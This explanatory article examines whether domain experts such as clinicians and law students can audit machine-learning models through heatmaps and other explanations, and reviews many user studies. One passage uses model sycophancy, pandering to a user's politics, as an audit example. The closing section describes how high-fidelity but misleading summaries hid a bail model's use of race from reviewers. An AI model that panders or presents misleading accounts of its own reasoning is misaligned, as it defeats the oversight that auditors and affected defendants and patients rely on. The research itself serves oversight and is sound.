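# Can domain experts without machine-learning training audit a model's internals?

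## What does it mean to audit a model's internals, and what would count as success?

An AI audit is a structured check of a machine-learning model for errors, biases and other risks. Most audits look only at what goes into a model and what comes out. Some also examine the model's internals: its weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the intermediate values it computes between input and answer. Engineers who build models have the training for this work, but they often cannot tell whether an answer makes sense in medicine, law or finance. Domain experts can, and here the term means people skilled in the field where a model operates, such as radiologists, lawyers or fraud analysts, who have no training in building models. Software makers offer them heatmaps, feature scores and other displays, which the makers say show how a model reached its answer. Experiments can test whether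 these displays help people catch real faults or only make them more confident.

Companies were already using domain experts to check models by 2020. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare, transport and other industries. They used the term "model breakers" for colleagues who know the field well enough to judge whether a model behaves as it should, but who may know little about machine learning. The interviewees wanted these colleagues' help partly because a model can reach high accuracy through a meaningless relationship in the data, which it may take a subject expert to recognise. A physician working on a model of hospital mortality worried about rare catastrophic mistakes that an accuracy figure can hide, such as leaving a critical patient untreated. Banks also had to satisfy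 regulators. Builders wanted other departments to trust their work too, although a display can win trust without helping anyone find a fault. Seventeen of the 22 interviewees were data scientists or machine-learning engineers, so the interviews show why builders wanted the experts' help but provide little evidence of how well the experts did.

Domain experts usually evaluate a model's outputs rather than its internals. In the oversight framework of *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for example, developers might monitor technical functions while domain experts evaluate outputs. Asking a radiologist to audit internals would depart from this division of work.

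### How a model turns an input into an answer

A neural network receives its input as numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an X-ray. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same with the first layer's output. Each number computed along the way is called an activation, and researchers also use the word for a whole list of them. The last layer produces a score for each possible label, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer.

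During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the scores match the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody specifies what any single activation should stand for, so the model can learn a shortcut, or spurious correlation, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but is not the right reason for the answer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that reports a tennis racket whenever a person is in the picture. That model would appear to work very well on ordinary photographs of tennis matches.

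### What an output audit can and cannot show

An output audit checks a model only by giving it inputs and examining its answers. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020), in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI*, describe how researchers feed new inputs to an algorithm, sometimes through scripts or invented user accounts, and review the results without needing to know its design. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least this kind of access. Output audits give concrete evidence about the system being audited, work for any type of model, and are easy to repeat. For example, an auditor can show that a hiring model scores the same CV lower under a different name without knowing why it does so.

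Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries can prove that a failure exists by producing it, but no finite number of queries can prove that a failure is absent unless the auditor adds assumptions. The auditor's choice of inputs also biases the result. Their example is sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model answers differently once users reveal that they are conservative or liberal. Sample conversations can only suggest that it does not. The auditor would have stronger evidence if a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell the two groups of users apart. But a classifier that could tell them apart would not prove that the model's answers differ, because a model may hold information about a user's politics without using it in its answers.

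An output audit also assumes that somebody can recognise a wrong answer. Scalable oversight is the study of methods for supervising AI systems when people cannot fully check the work themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), the difficulty arises when a system works too quickly for anyone to check what it has done, or takes on tasks that the person checking does not understand well enough. Most proposals try to make the human's judgement easier. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments. Recursive reward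 modelling hands parts of the judgement to other trained models, and process supervision checks each step of the reasoning. Evidence from a model's internals would also help, provided someone can read it correctly.

### How far the tools open the model

Casper and colleagues' case for internal access concerns auditors who can run technical tests themselves. A domain expert instead depends on a tool that makes the model's computation readable. Most such tools produce a post hoc explanation, an account of a decision that a separate method generates after training. The most common form is the attribution map, a heatmap or list of scores meant to show how much each part of the input influenced the output. Two attribution maps can look alike even when the methods that produced them had very different access to the model.

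LIME needs no access to the model's internals. To explain a loan decision, it creates many slightly altered copies of the application, gets the model's score for each, and fits a weighted sum to those scores, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The loan officer sees the sum's coefficients as feature scores. The weighted sum is a surrogate, a simple stand-in that imitates the model near one case. Because it is built entirely from queries, LIME is in effect a small output audit with an automatic summary. That summary can be unstable. A data scientist in finance interviewed for Hong and colleagues' study got very different results from LIME on each run, depending on the random seed and the choice of features.

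Other methods use the model's structure. SHAP divides the difference between a model's score for one case and a baseline score among the input features. Its general-purpose version works by querying the model, but TreeSHAP, a variant for models built from decision trees, reads the branching rules and the values stored at the ends of the branches, so it can calculate the shares without sampling. The expert still sees a list of feature scores, and those scores still depend on the choice of baseline, which is made outside the model. Chen and colleagues note that a different baseline can give a significantly different explanation.

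Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced for image models, needs both activations and gradients. A gradient measures how much the score for a label would change if one activation rose slightly. The later layers of an image network hold a stack of grids of activations, or feature maps, that preserve the rough layout of the picture. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map $A^k$ to obtain that map's importance for a label $c$ with score $y^c$, where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid:

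$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds the maps together, each multiplied by its importance, and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

For one standard network, the result is a 14-by-14 grid, which software stretches over the original image as a heatmap. The heatmap shows a location but not the reason for the network's choice. Selvaraju and colleagues themselves observe that a coarse heatmap over a cat does not reveal why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. They had to combine it with a second, finer-grained method to recover the stripes and pointed ears.

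The methods that go furthest into a model's internals read its activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a layer's activations carry some piece of information. Feature visualization shows a person a real or synthetic image that strongly activates one unit of the network. A newer approach trains an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder to find directions in the activations that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing.

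Many studies described as looking inside a model use tools like LIME, which use only its inputs and outputs. Their results are evidence about how people read a summary of a model's behaviour, but provide little evidence about whether people could read its activations.

Access to the internals does not guarantee a good explanation either. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, and an unfaithful explanation can be very plausible. Chen and colleagues also distinguish faithfulness from usefulness. Researchers can often measure faithfulness automatically, but a faithful explanation may still not help anyone do a particular job, so they have to test whether it helps people do that job.

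### Three different jobs

Most experiments measure whether a person can notice one wrong answer. For example, a doctor sees a case with the model's diagnosis and either accepts or overrides that diagnosis. Accepting a wrong answer is called overreliance, and rejecting a right one is called underreliance. Success means overriding every wrong answer and no right ones, so the researcher must know the correct answer for every case.

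Finding a systematic flaw requires judging the model as a whole. The flaw may be a shortcut or a slice, which is a group of similar inputs on which the model performs worse than average, such as X-rays from one type of portable scanner. A doctor could correct every mistake on those X-rays without noticing what they have in common. To test whether people can find such flaws, Chen and colleagues recommend using models whose flaws the researchers already know. In their tennis example, they train some models on data with an artificial link between two objects and others on data without it, then score people on how well they tell the two kinds of model apart. The clean models matter as much as the flawed ones, because a participant who calls every model flawed will be right about all the flawed ones.

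An auditor may also have to describe what a single unit, or a direction in the activations, responds to. A label such as "dog faces" can sound right and be wrong, so the description has to be tested. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes two tests that adapt well to this task. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and a new input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person must say what change to the input would produce a different output. The equivalent for a single unit is to predict which new images will activate it strongly, and which edits would stop them from doing so.

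Skill at one of these jobs is weak evidence of skill at another. For example, a lawyer might describe a component perfectly but not know whether it caused a particular wrong answer.

### What a study has to compare

A study of explanations needs at least three groups: one that works without AI, one that sees only the model's answer, and one that sees the answer with an explanation. Studies that skip the second group cannot separate the value of the explanation from the value of the answer. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), which tests language models as stand-ins for human participants, acknowledges this limit in its own design, because its control condition has no AI prediction and its other conditions supply both a prediction and an explanation.

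A fourth arm receives a placebo, text or graphics that look like an explanation but carry no useful information. This arm tests whether people respond to an explanation's content or merely to its presence. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants judged how large a model's error was. All of them saw the input features, SHAP scores and performance figures, and some also read a written explanation. Accuracy was 45.0% with no written explanation, 47.9% with a real one and 45.8% with a placebo written for a different case, differences well within chance. Mean confidence was 3.81 with no written explanation, 3.95 with a real one and 3.90 with a placebo. The rise in confidence was statistically clear for real explanations and borderline for placebos, and confidence did not differ detectably between the two.

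Researchers do not agree on what counts as a placebo explanation. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) mainly used restatements of facts that participants already had, and treats random, misleading or false explanations as generally unsuitable for a baseline. By that standard, an explanation borrowed from another case is a doubtful placebo, because it might mislead participants and so make the real explanation look better by comparison. Experiments with fraud analysts have also used placebo arms. Asking people whether they liked an explanation is no substitute for a placebo comparison. In a puzzle task reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), participants were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones, but scored lower with the placebos.

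The choice of participants and task matters as much as the choice of arms. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels of evaluation. In the most demanding, professionals do their real work or a shortened version of it, and a good baseline is how much an explanation written by a human colleague would help them. In the second, lay people do simplified tasks, which costs less and allows larger samples. In the third, a formula scores the explanation without any participants. Most of the evidence comes from the middle level. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice only when they should, and 20 of them used lay people or crowd workers. Seven used a simulated AI system. In 20 of the 22, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which makes its influence easy to measure. But a first answer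 can anchor the final one, and in many workplaces the advice is on the screen from the start.

### Why accuracy alone does not answer the question

Sixteen of those 22 experiments reported the accuracy of the final decisions, and only 13 measured overreliance. Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. Suppose a model is wrong in 20 of 100 cases. A reviewer checks all 100 without explanations, then checks a comparable set with them.

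| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers overridden (of 20) | 8 | 5 |
| Right answers overridden (of 80) | 4 | 0 |
| Answers accepted | 88 | 95 |
| Correct in the end | 84 | 85 |

The final score is the model's 80 right answers, plus the errors the reviewer fixed, minus the right answers the reviewer changed to wrong ones. It rose from 80 + 8 − 4 = 84 to 80 + 5 − 0 = 85. Accuracy rose by one point because the reviewer no longer changed four right answers to wrong ones, but the reviewer also fixed three fewer errors, so the share of errors caught fell from 40% to 25%.

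Whether that is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is *c* times as bad as a needless override, the total harm is 12*c* + 4 without explanations and 15*c* with them, so the explanations make things worse when *c* exceeds 4/3. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as an unnecessary second scan, the totals are 124 without explanations and 150 with them.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, show why the problem is general. If a reviewer cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts a share *A* of them at random, the expected final accuracy is *Ap* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's accuracy. This rises with *A* whenever the model beats chance. With a model that is right 80% of the time, raising acceptance from 50% to 90% lifts final accuracy from 50% to 74%. Anything that makes reviewers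 accept more answers will therefore look like a successful explanation, even if they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Schoeffer and colleagues also propose a score for the quality of reliance, which places the result between the worst and best possible at a given rate of acceptance. In the example, this score still favors the reviewer who catches fewer errors. A reviewer who overrides 12 answers can finish with anywhere from 68 to 92 correct, so 84 earns a score of 0.67. A reviewer who overrides five can finish with anywhere from 75 to 85, so 85 earns a perfect 1, even though three quarters of the errors remain. For an audit, a study has to report separately how often people overrode wrong answers and how often they overrode right ones.

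The pattern occurs in real data. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw the system's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, with a written explanation of each. The second group was more accurate than the first (66.9% against 61.8%) but overrode less of the wrong advice (35.4% against 43.8%). Most of the difference in overriding came from the separate verdicts. Across the whole experiment, showing them cut the overriding of wrong advice from 41.9% to 35.8%, whereas the written explanations made no clear difference to it. Even the more accurate group scored well below the 75% it would have reached by accepting all the advice.

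## Do heatmaps help clinicians notice that a medical model is wrong?

When a model reads medical images, the explanation that clinicians see is usually a heatmap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of such models. Attribution maps appeared in 37 of them, and Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). A doctor who sees that a model relied on the wrong part of an X-ray could disregard its diagnosis.

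Researchers can test whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a model's errors only if some of the model's answers are wrong and the researchers record what clinicians then decide. In 21 of the 51 studies, researchers had specialists inspect the explanations or asked clinicians for their opinions, but did not measure whether any diagnosis changed.

### What a heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM takes its feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Selvaraju and colleagues chose this layer as a compromise, because its units respond to complex patterns, such as parts of objects, and it is the last layer that keeps the layout of the picture. The heat in each cell of the grid is the weighted sum of the maps' activations there, or zero if that sum is negative.

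Suppose a network scores a chest X-ray for pneumonia using two feature maps, with weights of 0.5 and −0.3. A cell with activations of 4 and 2 totals 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 and gets a warm colour. A cell with activations of 1 and 5 totals 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0, which is set to zero, so the cell stays blank.

The sum does not show which feature maps contributed to it. A total of 2.0 could come from a map that responds to cloudy lung tissue (0.5 × 4) or from one that responds to a heart monitor's wire (0.25 × 8), and both cells would have the same colour. A heatmap can therefore show where the evidence for an answer was without showing what that evidence was.

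Grad-CAM also loses detail. If software stretches a 14-by-14 grid over an X-ray 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 2.5 centimetres across, which is wider than many early tumours. Because Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, the map leaves out regions that counted against the label. If a model misses a tumour, its heatmap for "tumour" may be blank where the tumour is.

A heatmap should therefore help most when the model relies on something unrelated to the disease. If the map highlights the right spot but the model mistakes a harmless scar for a tumour, the map may look the same as it would for a correct answer. Selvaraju and colleagues found that untrained people could use a sharper version of the maps to tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same predictions. This is some reason for optimism, but comparing two networks is a different task from rejecting a wrong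 answer.

### A biased model and 457 clinicians

Sarah Jabbour, Michael Sjoding, Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested heatmaps in the situation where they ought to be most useful. Their randomized study, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each was asked to read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. After seeing the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, the clinician judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

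The main comparison uses eight of the nine vignettes. Two came without AI, to establish a baseline. Three came with ratings from a model trained to be reasonably accurate, and three with ratings from a model the team had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over. The team randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the ratings alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

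Clinicians could reasonably have noticed from the heatmaps that the biased models were wrong. In an example published by the University of Michigan, the highlighted areas lie over bone, outside the lungs, because the model was responding to signs of age such as low bone density. The patient did not have pneumonia, but some clinicians still diagnosed it.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time (95% confidence interval: 68.3% to 77.8%). The table shows how much accuracy changed from that baseline.

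| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model's ratings | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model's ratings with heatmaps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model's ratings | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model's ratings with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased models, the heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The study therefore does not rule out that heatmaps slightly reduced accuracy, or that they restored more than half of the accuracy lost to the biased models. But even with heatmaps, the whole interval for the biased models lies below the baseline, so these clinicians would have diagnosed more accurately without AI.

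The study measured diagnostic accuracy, so it can't rule out that some clinicians noticed the odd highlighting but didn't know what to make of it. Jabbour's explanation is that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is meant to communicate and what the one in front of them shows. The participants were also answering a survey rather than treating patients, and they had no colleagues to ask.

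### What neurosurgeons changed after seeing the map

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in residency training, to read 25 brain MRI scans of patients with a glioma, a type of brain tumour. The surgeons had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the highest grade, or a lower-grade glioma. They first answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing the AI's grade, and again after seeing a heatmap. This order let the researchers measure what the AI's grade and the heatmap each added.

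The heatmaps came from SmoothGrad, which measures how sensitive the model's output is to each part of the scan and averages the results over copies of the scan with random noise added. Jin and colleagues had compared 16 methods and chosen this one because it reflected the model's computation most faithfully. Surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's grade, and 88.5% with both the grade and the heatmap. The AI on its own scored 88%. The improvement from the grade was statistically significant, but the further improvement from the heatmap was well within chance. Because SmoothGrad was the most faithful method tested, an unfaithful heatmap is a less likely explanation for the lack of a clear benefit.

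That score means the AI was wrong on three of the 25 scans. The paper reports 89 decisions by the surgeons on these three scans. They got 50 right on their own, 42 after seeing the AI's wrong grade, and 43 after seeing the heatmap. With the heatmap, they corrected three decisions in which they had shared the AI's mistake, but changed two others from right to wrong. Nearly all of the benefit of the AI's help came from agreeing with a model that was usually right. On the scans it graded correctly, right decisions rose from 576 out of 670 to 612 with its grade and 616 with the heatmap.

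Three scans are a very small sample, and Jin and colleagues question the recorded diagnosis of one scan that the AI supposedly got wrong. Their study is much better evidence that heatmaps added little to overall accuracy than it is about whether heatmaps help clinicians notice errors.

The surgeons also rated, from 0 to 10, how closely each heatmap matched their own judgement. In the paper's printed examples, a map for a correctly graded scan averaged 3.1 and a map for a wrongly graded one averaged 4.1, so a surgeon who treated a poor match as a warning would have rejected the correct grade before the wrong one. Before showing each map, the researchers asked whether the surgeon wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. Surgeons were more likely to want the map when the AI had disagreed with them. In a hospital, where opening the map would be optional,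 errors that the surgeon and the model share might therefore go unchecked.

### Radiographers and changes of mind

In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), participants saw the heatmap before the AI's verdict, whereas the neurosurgeons already knew the AI's grade when the heatmap appeared. The participants were 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays. Each received three examinations of bones between the fingers and the upper arm, drawn at random from a set of 21. They looked for an injury or disease in each image, first without a heatmap and then with one. They then saw the AI's verdict on the whole examination, with its confidence as a percentage.

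The model had done well on its original test data but was wrong on nine of the 21 hospital examinations in this study. In one case, it missed an abnormality while reporting 99.3% confidence.

On the nine examinations that the AI got wrong, participants were right 62.3% of the time on their own, 58.8% after seeing the heatmaps and 57.5% after seeing the AI's verdict. That decline was not statistically clear. On the examinations that the AI got right, participants' accuracy was 49.2% after the heatmaps and 62.6% after the verdict. The clearest effect of the heatmaps was to lower accuracy on examinations that did contain an injury or disease, from 65.9% to 57.6%. Accuracy on those examinations then rose to 72.4% after the verdict. Students reported changing their minds after a heatmap 23.5% of the time, compared with 14.3% for qualified radiographers.

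These percentages are an unreliable guide to hospital performance, because about 43% of participants used a mobile phone, only 3% used a diagnostic workstation, and unaided accuracy was barely better than chance. The comparison between heatmaps and the verdict is also uneven, because participants judged single images with the heatmaps but the whole examination with the verdict. Still, the study provides no evidence that heatmaps helped participants recognise wrong answers.

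More experienced readers were much harder to persuade. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2024), 12 radiographers with postgraduate training in writing diagnostic reports each read 18 examinations with Grad-CAM maps and the AI's verdicts. They said the AI's feedback would change their minds in two of 216 cases and might in 35. Where they had found an abnormality, they completely disagreed with the location the map highlighted for 45.8% of images and fully agreed for 22.2%. But the readers' majority view matched the AI's verdict on 26 of the study's 30 examinations.

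The study didn't test whether heatmaps help readers catch errors, because the researchers had no independent diagnoses and treated the participants' majority view as the truth. But it does show a practical difficulty: if maps often look wrong beside answers that the reader accepts, a wrong-looking map is a poor sign that the answer is wrong. The radiographers also trusted the model more when its map matched the spot they had already picked. Such a match would be reassuring only if the reader and the model were unlikely to make the same mistake.

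### The right place and the wrong reading

Lung scans offer an example of such a shared mistake. Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022), in *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, asked 36 radiologists to describe the regions that had most influenced a lung cancer model. To make an occlusion map, software covers one small block of a CT scan, runs the model again and records how much the cancer score changes. It repeats this for every block in the scan. Like LIME, the method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

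The 20 scans included three benign cases that the model had classified as malignant and two cancers that it had classified as benign. The radiologists marked 41 distinct areas and agreed on the main label, such as "nodule" or "vessel", for only five (12%). Agreement was almost perfect for several blood vessels and for an area of diaphragm or rib, but much weaker for the growths that a cancer screener most needs to judge.

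In the benign cases that the model called malignant, most of the radiologists labelled the highlighted areas as nodules. They also used words that suggest cancer, such as "adenocarcinoma" and "lobulated", more often than they did for the benign cases that the model got right. The areas behind the model's errors looked suspicious to the radiologists too. Gandomkar and colleagues conclude that showing radiologists the important areas would not be enough for them to rule out some of these false alarms.

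The study included five wrong answers, but participants did not have to accept or reject a diagnosis, so it can't show how often they would catch errors. It also had no group that described the same scans without highlighting. Some of the disagreement may be because the 36 participants came from different countries and described what they saw in their own words.

### Drawing a box around the suspicious region

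The most favourable result on wrong answers comes from a study of a simpler display. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, asked six radiologists to read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and say whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan for a possible lung lesion. One of the researchers had chosen every answer presented as AI output, and had made 12 of them wrong, but the radiologists believed they were evaluating several real AI programs.

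In four of those 12 cases, the supposed AI called a cancer "normal", and in the other eight it called a healthy chest "abnormal". In two sessions, the radiologists were told that the AI's results would be kept on file, and in one of these a box also marked the suspicious region. In another session, they were told that the results would not be saved. The analysis covers five radiologists because the sixth did not fully believe the cover story. The table gives the estimated error rates on the 12 manipulated cases.

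| Session | Cancers missed (AI said "normal") | Needless follow-up scans (AI said "abnormal") |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept on file, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The AI's wrong answers did great harm in every session that used it. Adding the box cut missed cancers from 33.0% to 20.7%, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). Needless scans also fell, but not significantly (p = 0.19).

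The improvement is weak evidence that the boxes helped anyone examine the AI's reasoning. A box appeared only when the AI classified an X-ray as "abnormal", so the four cases where the AI missed a cancer had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other X-rays and left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists were reading the same 90 X-rays for the fourth time, so practice could have produced the same improvement. The difference is also only two or three decisions out of 20 per session, from five radiologists reading four cases each.

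When a box marked a healthy region as suspicious, the radiologists still asked for a needless scan about 80% of the time. When the AI correctly reported a cancer, they were more likely to order the follow-up scan if they saw a box. Marking a region may simply make a positive answer more persuasive, which helps when the answer is right.

A larger mammography experiment with simulated advice had a similar result. In this study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), described by Ud Din and colleagues, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, whether shown alone or with numerical scores. The researchers designed these explanations by hand, so a technical fault in Grad-CAM or a similar method cannot explain the result.

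### Reader studies from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers have tried to show what a model responds to in an image, as well as where. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, built a model that estimates the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image by comparing parts of the image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation is, in effect, that a fetus looks 30 weeks old because it resembles an earlier one of that age. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated ages for 65 images in each of three stages. Their average error was 23.5 days alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days with both the estimate and the explanations. The improvement from adding explanations was small enough that it could be due to chance.

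Every estimate in this study was off by some amount, so Nicolson and colleagues asked whether people relied on the model when it was closer than they were and ignored it when it was further off. They did so 65.8% of the time with estimates alone and 69.2% with explanations, again a difference that could be due to chance, though their confidence rose slightly. Participants varied widely. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98% after the explanations appeared, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Neither age nor clinical experience predicted who would benefit, although those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve. None of the ten had trained to judge age by eye, which may have made them readier to defer to the model.

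*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a far better result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about a quarter, though seeing each image a second time could explain part of both changes. The maps missed or barely marked a lesion in only three to five images, so the radiologists had few chances to overrule a map that had missed something. The result is therefore mainly evidence about how much the maps help when the model works.

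### How strong the evidence is

Most of the studies are small. The median study in Ud Din and colleagues' review had ten clinicians. The reviewers judged 31 studies to be at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, although they automatically counted any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. They also note a lack of randomized controlled trials. The largest study they included had 118 participants, so the review does not cover the larger Michigan experiment, which randomly assigned clinicians to the displays but did not follow real patients.

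Of the 34 studies in the review that explicitly measured decisions, 23 reported a positive effect. The reviewers count the neurosurgeon study among the 23, citing the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, but almost all of that rise came from the AI's grade, not the heatmap. They acknowledge elsewhere that the heatmaps added no clear benefit. Studies without a group that saw only the AI's answer can inflate the total in the same way.

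Clinicians' trust in a model is an even weaker guide to whether they notice its mistakes. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies of how explanations affect that trust. Trust rose in five, did not clearly change in three, and depended on the explanation in two. In one of the ten, Gaube and colleagues (2023) gave physicians correct advice about X-rays. Marks on the image improved the diagnoses of physicians who were not radiologists, but made no clear difference to radiologists. Because all the advice was correct, the study cannot show whether either group would have caught a mistake. In another, on chemotherapy prescriptions, Naiseh and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made 41 medical practitioners more inclined to accept recommendations but did not help them identify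 the incorrect ones.

Only six of the 51 imaging studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a model's mistakes. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made matters worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies where explanations made matters worse, ten clinicians went along with the AI 86% of the time on cases where the researchers had deliberately made it wrong. Both positive results came from Cabitza and colleagues, who replaced the usual display with one that required readers to make a comparison. In one study, 16 readers saw similar past cases, and in the other, ten saw the evidence for a diagnosis beside the evidence against it.

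## Can lawyers judge a model from an explanation of it?

A lawyer may have to decide whether a court should use a model at all, whereas clinicians usually look at a heatmap to check one diagnosis. The lawyer's question arises because the law forbids some grounds for a decision even when they predict the outcome well. In the United States, for example, judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits in jail until trial, and a model that advises them should not rely on the defendant's race. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) tested whether law students would reject a bail model that relied on race, and whether an explanation could persuade them to accept it.

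### A bail model that used race and gender

The researchers recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 said they knew bail decisions in depth and 31 had at least some familiarity with them. They showed the students 37 features from the records of about 32,000 defendants, ranging from past arrests to marital status, and asked which a model should use and which it should leave out. The students most wanted the model to leave out race and gender, and to use previous jail stays and failures to appear in court.

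Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring both of the features the students wanted. It was 83% accurate at predicting which defendants would flee or commit a new crime. The model was a short list of if-then rules, one of which classed a Black man who paid no rent as risky. They kept it this simple so that they could show some students exactly how it worked.

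The researchers also produced three summaries of the model, again as if-then rules. They used a program to search for rules that gave nearly the same answers as the model, and controlled which features the rules had to include or avoid. They then randomly showed each of 41 students either the real rules or one of the summaries, and asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

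| What the students saw | Names race and gender | Names past jail terms and missed court dates | Same answer as the model | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The 41 students were split into four groups of about ten, so one person's answer moved a group's percentage by around ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% could easily be chance. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap between those figures and 10%, but the size of that gap is uncertain. Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the most misleading summary made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model, but that ratio depends on roughly one student having accepted the real rules.

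The students' written reasons fit the numbers, because most were about whether race and gender appeared in the rules. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but most students who saw a summary without race and gender still accepted the model.

### Why a near-perfect match can mislead

Developers often judge a summary of this kind by its fidelity, which is the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani first define the error of an explanation $E$ of a model $B$:

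$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\big[\ell(E(x),B(x))\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is 0 when the two answers agree and 1 when they differ, and the average is over the cases $x$ in the data. Fidelity is $1-L(E,B)$. It compares only answers, so it is a weaker standard than faithfulness, which concerns the computation behind them.

Their proof that perfect fidelity can mislead uses two features, $x_1$, which the model may use, and $x_2$, which it may not. In the data, the two are always equal. The model answers 1 whenever $x_2 \ge 0$, so it relies entirely on the forbidden feature. The explanation is the rule "answer 1 whenever $x_1 \ge 0$". If both features are 0.7, the model and the explanation both answer 1, and if both are −0.4, they both answer 0. Since $x_1 = x_2$ in every case, they never disagree:

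$$L(E,B)=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\mathbb{I}[x_1\ge 0],\,\mathbb{I}[x_2\ge 0])\big]=0$$

(The symbol $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.) The explanation has 100% fidelity, but it mentions only the permitted feature, while the model uses only the forbidden one.

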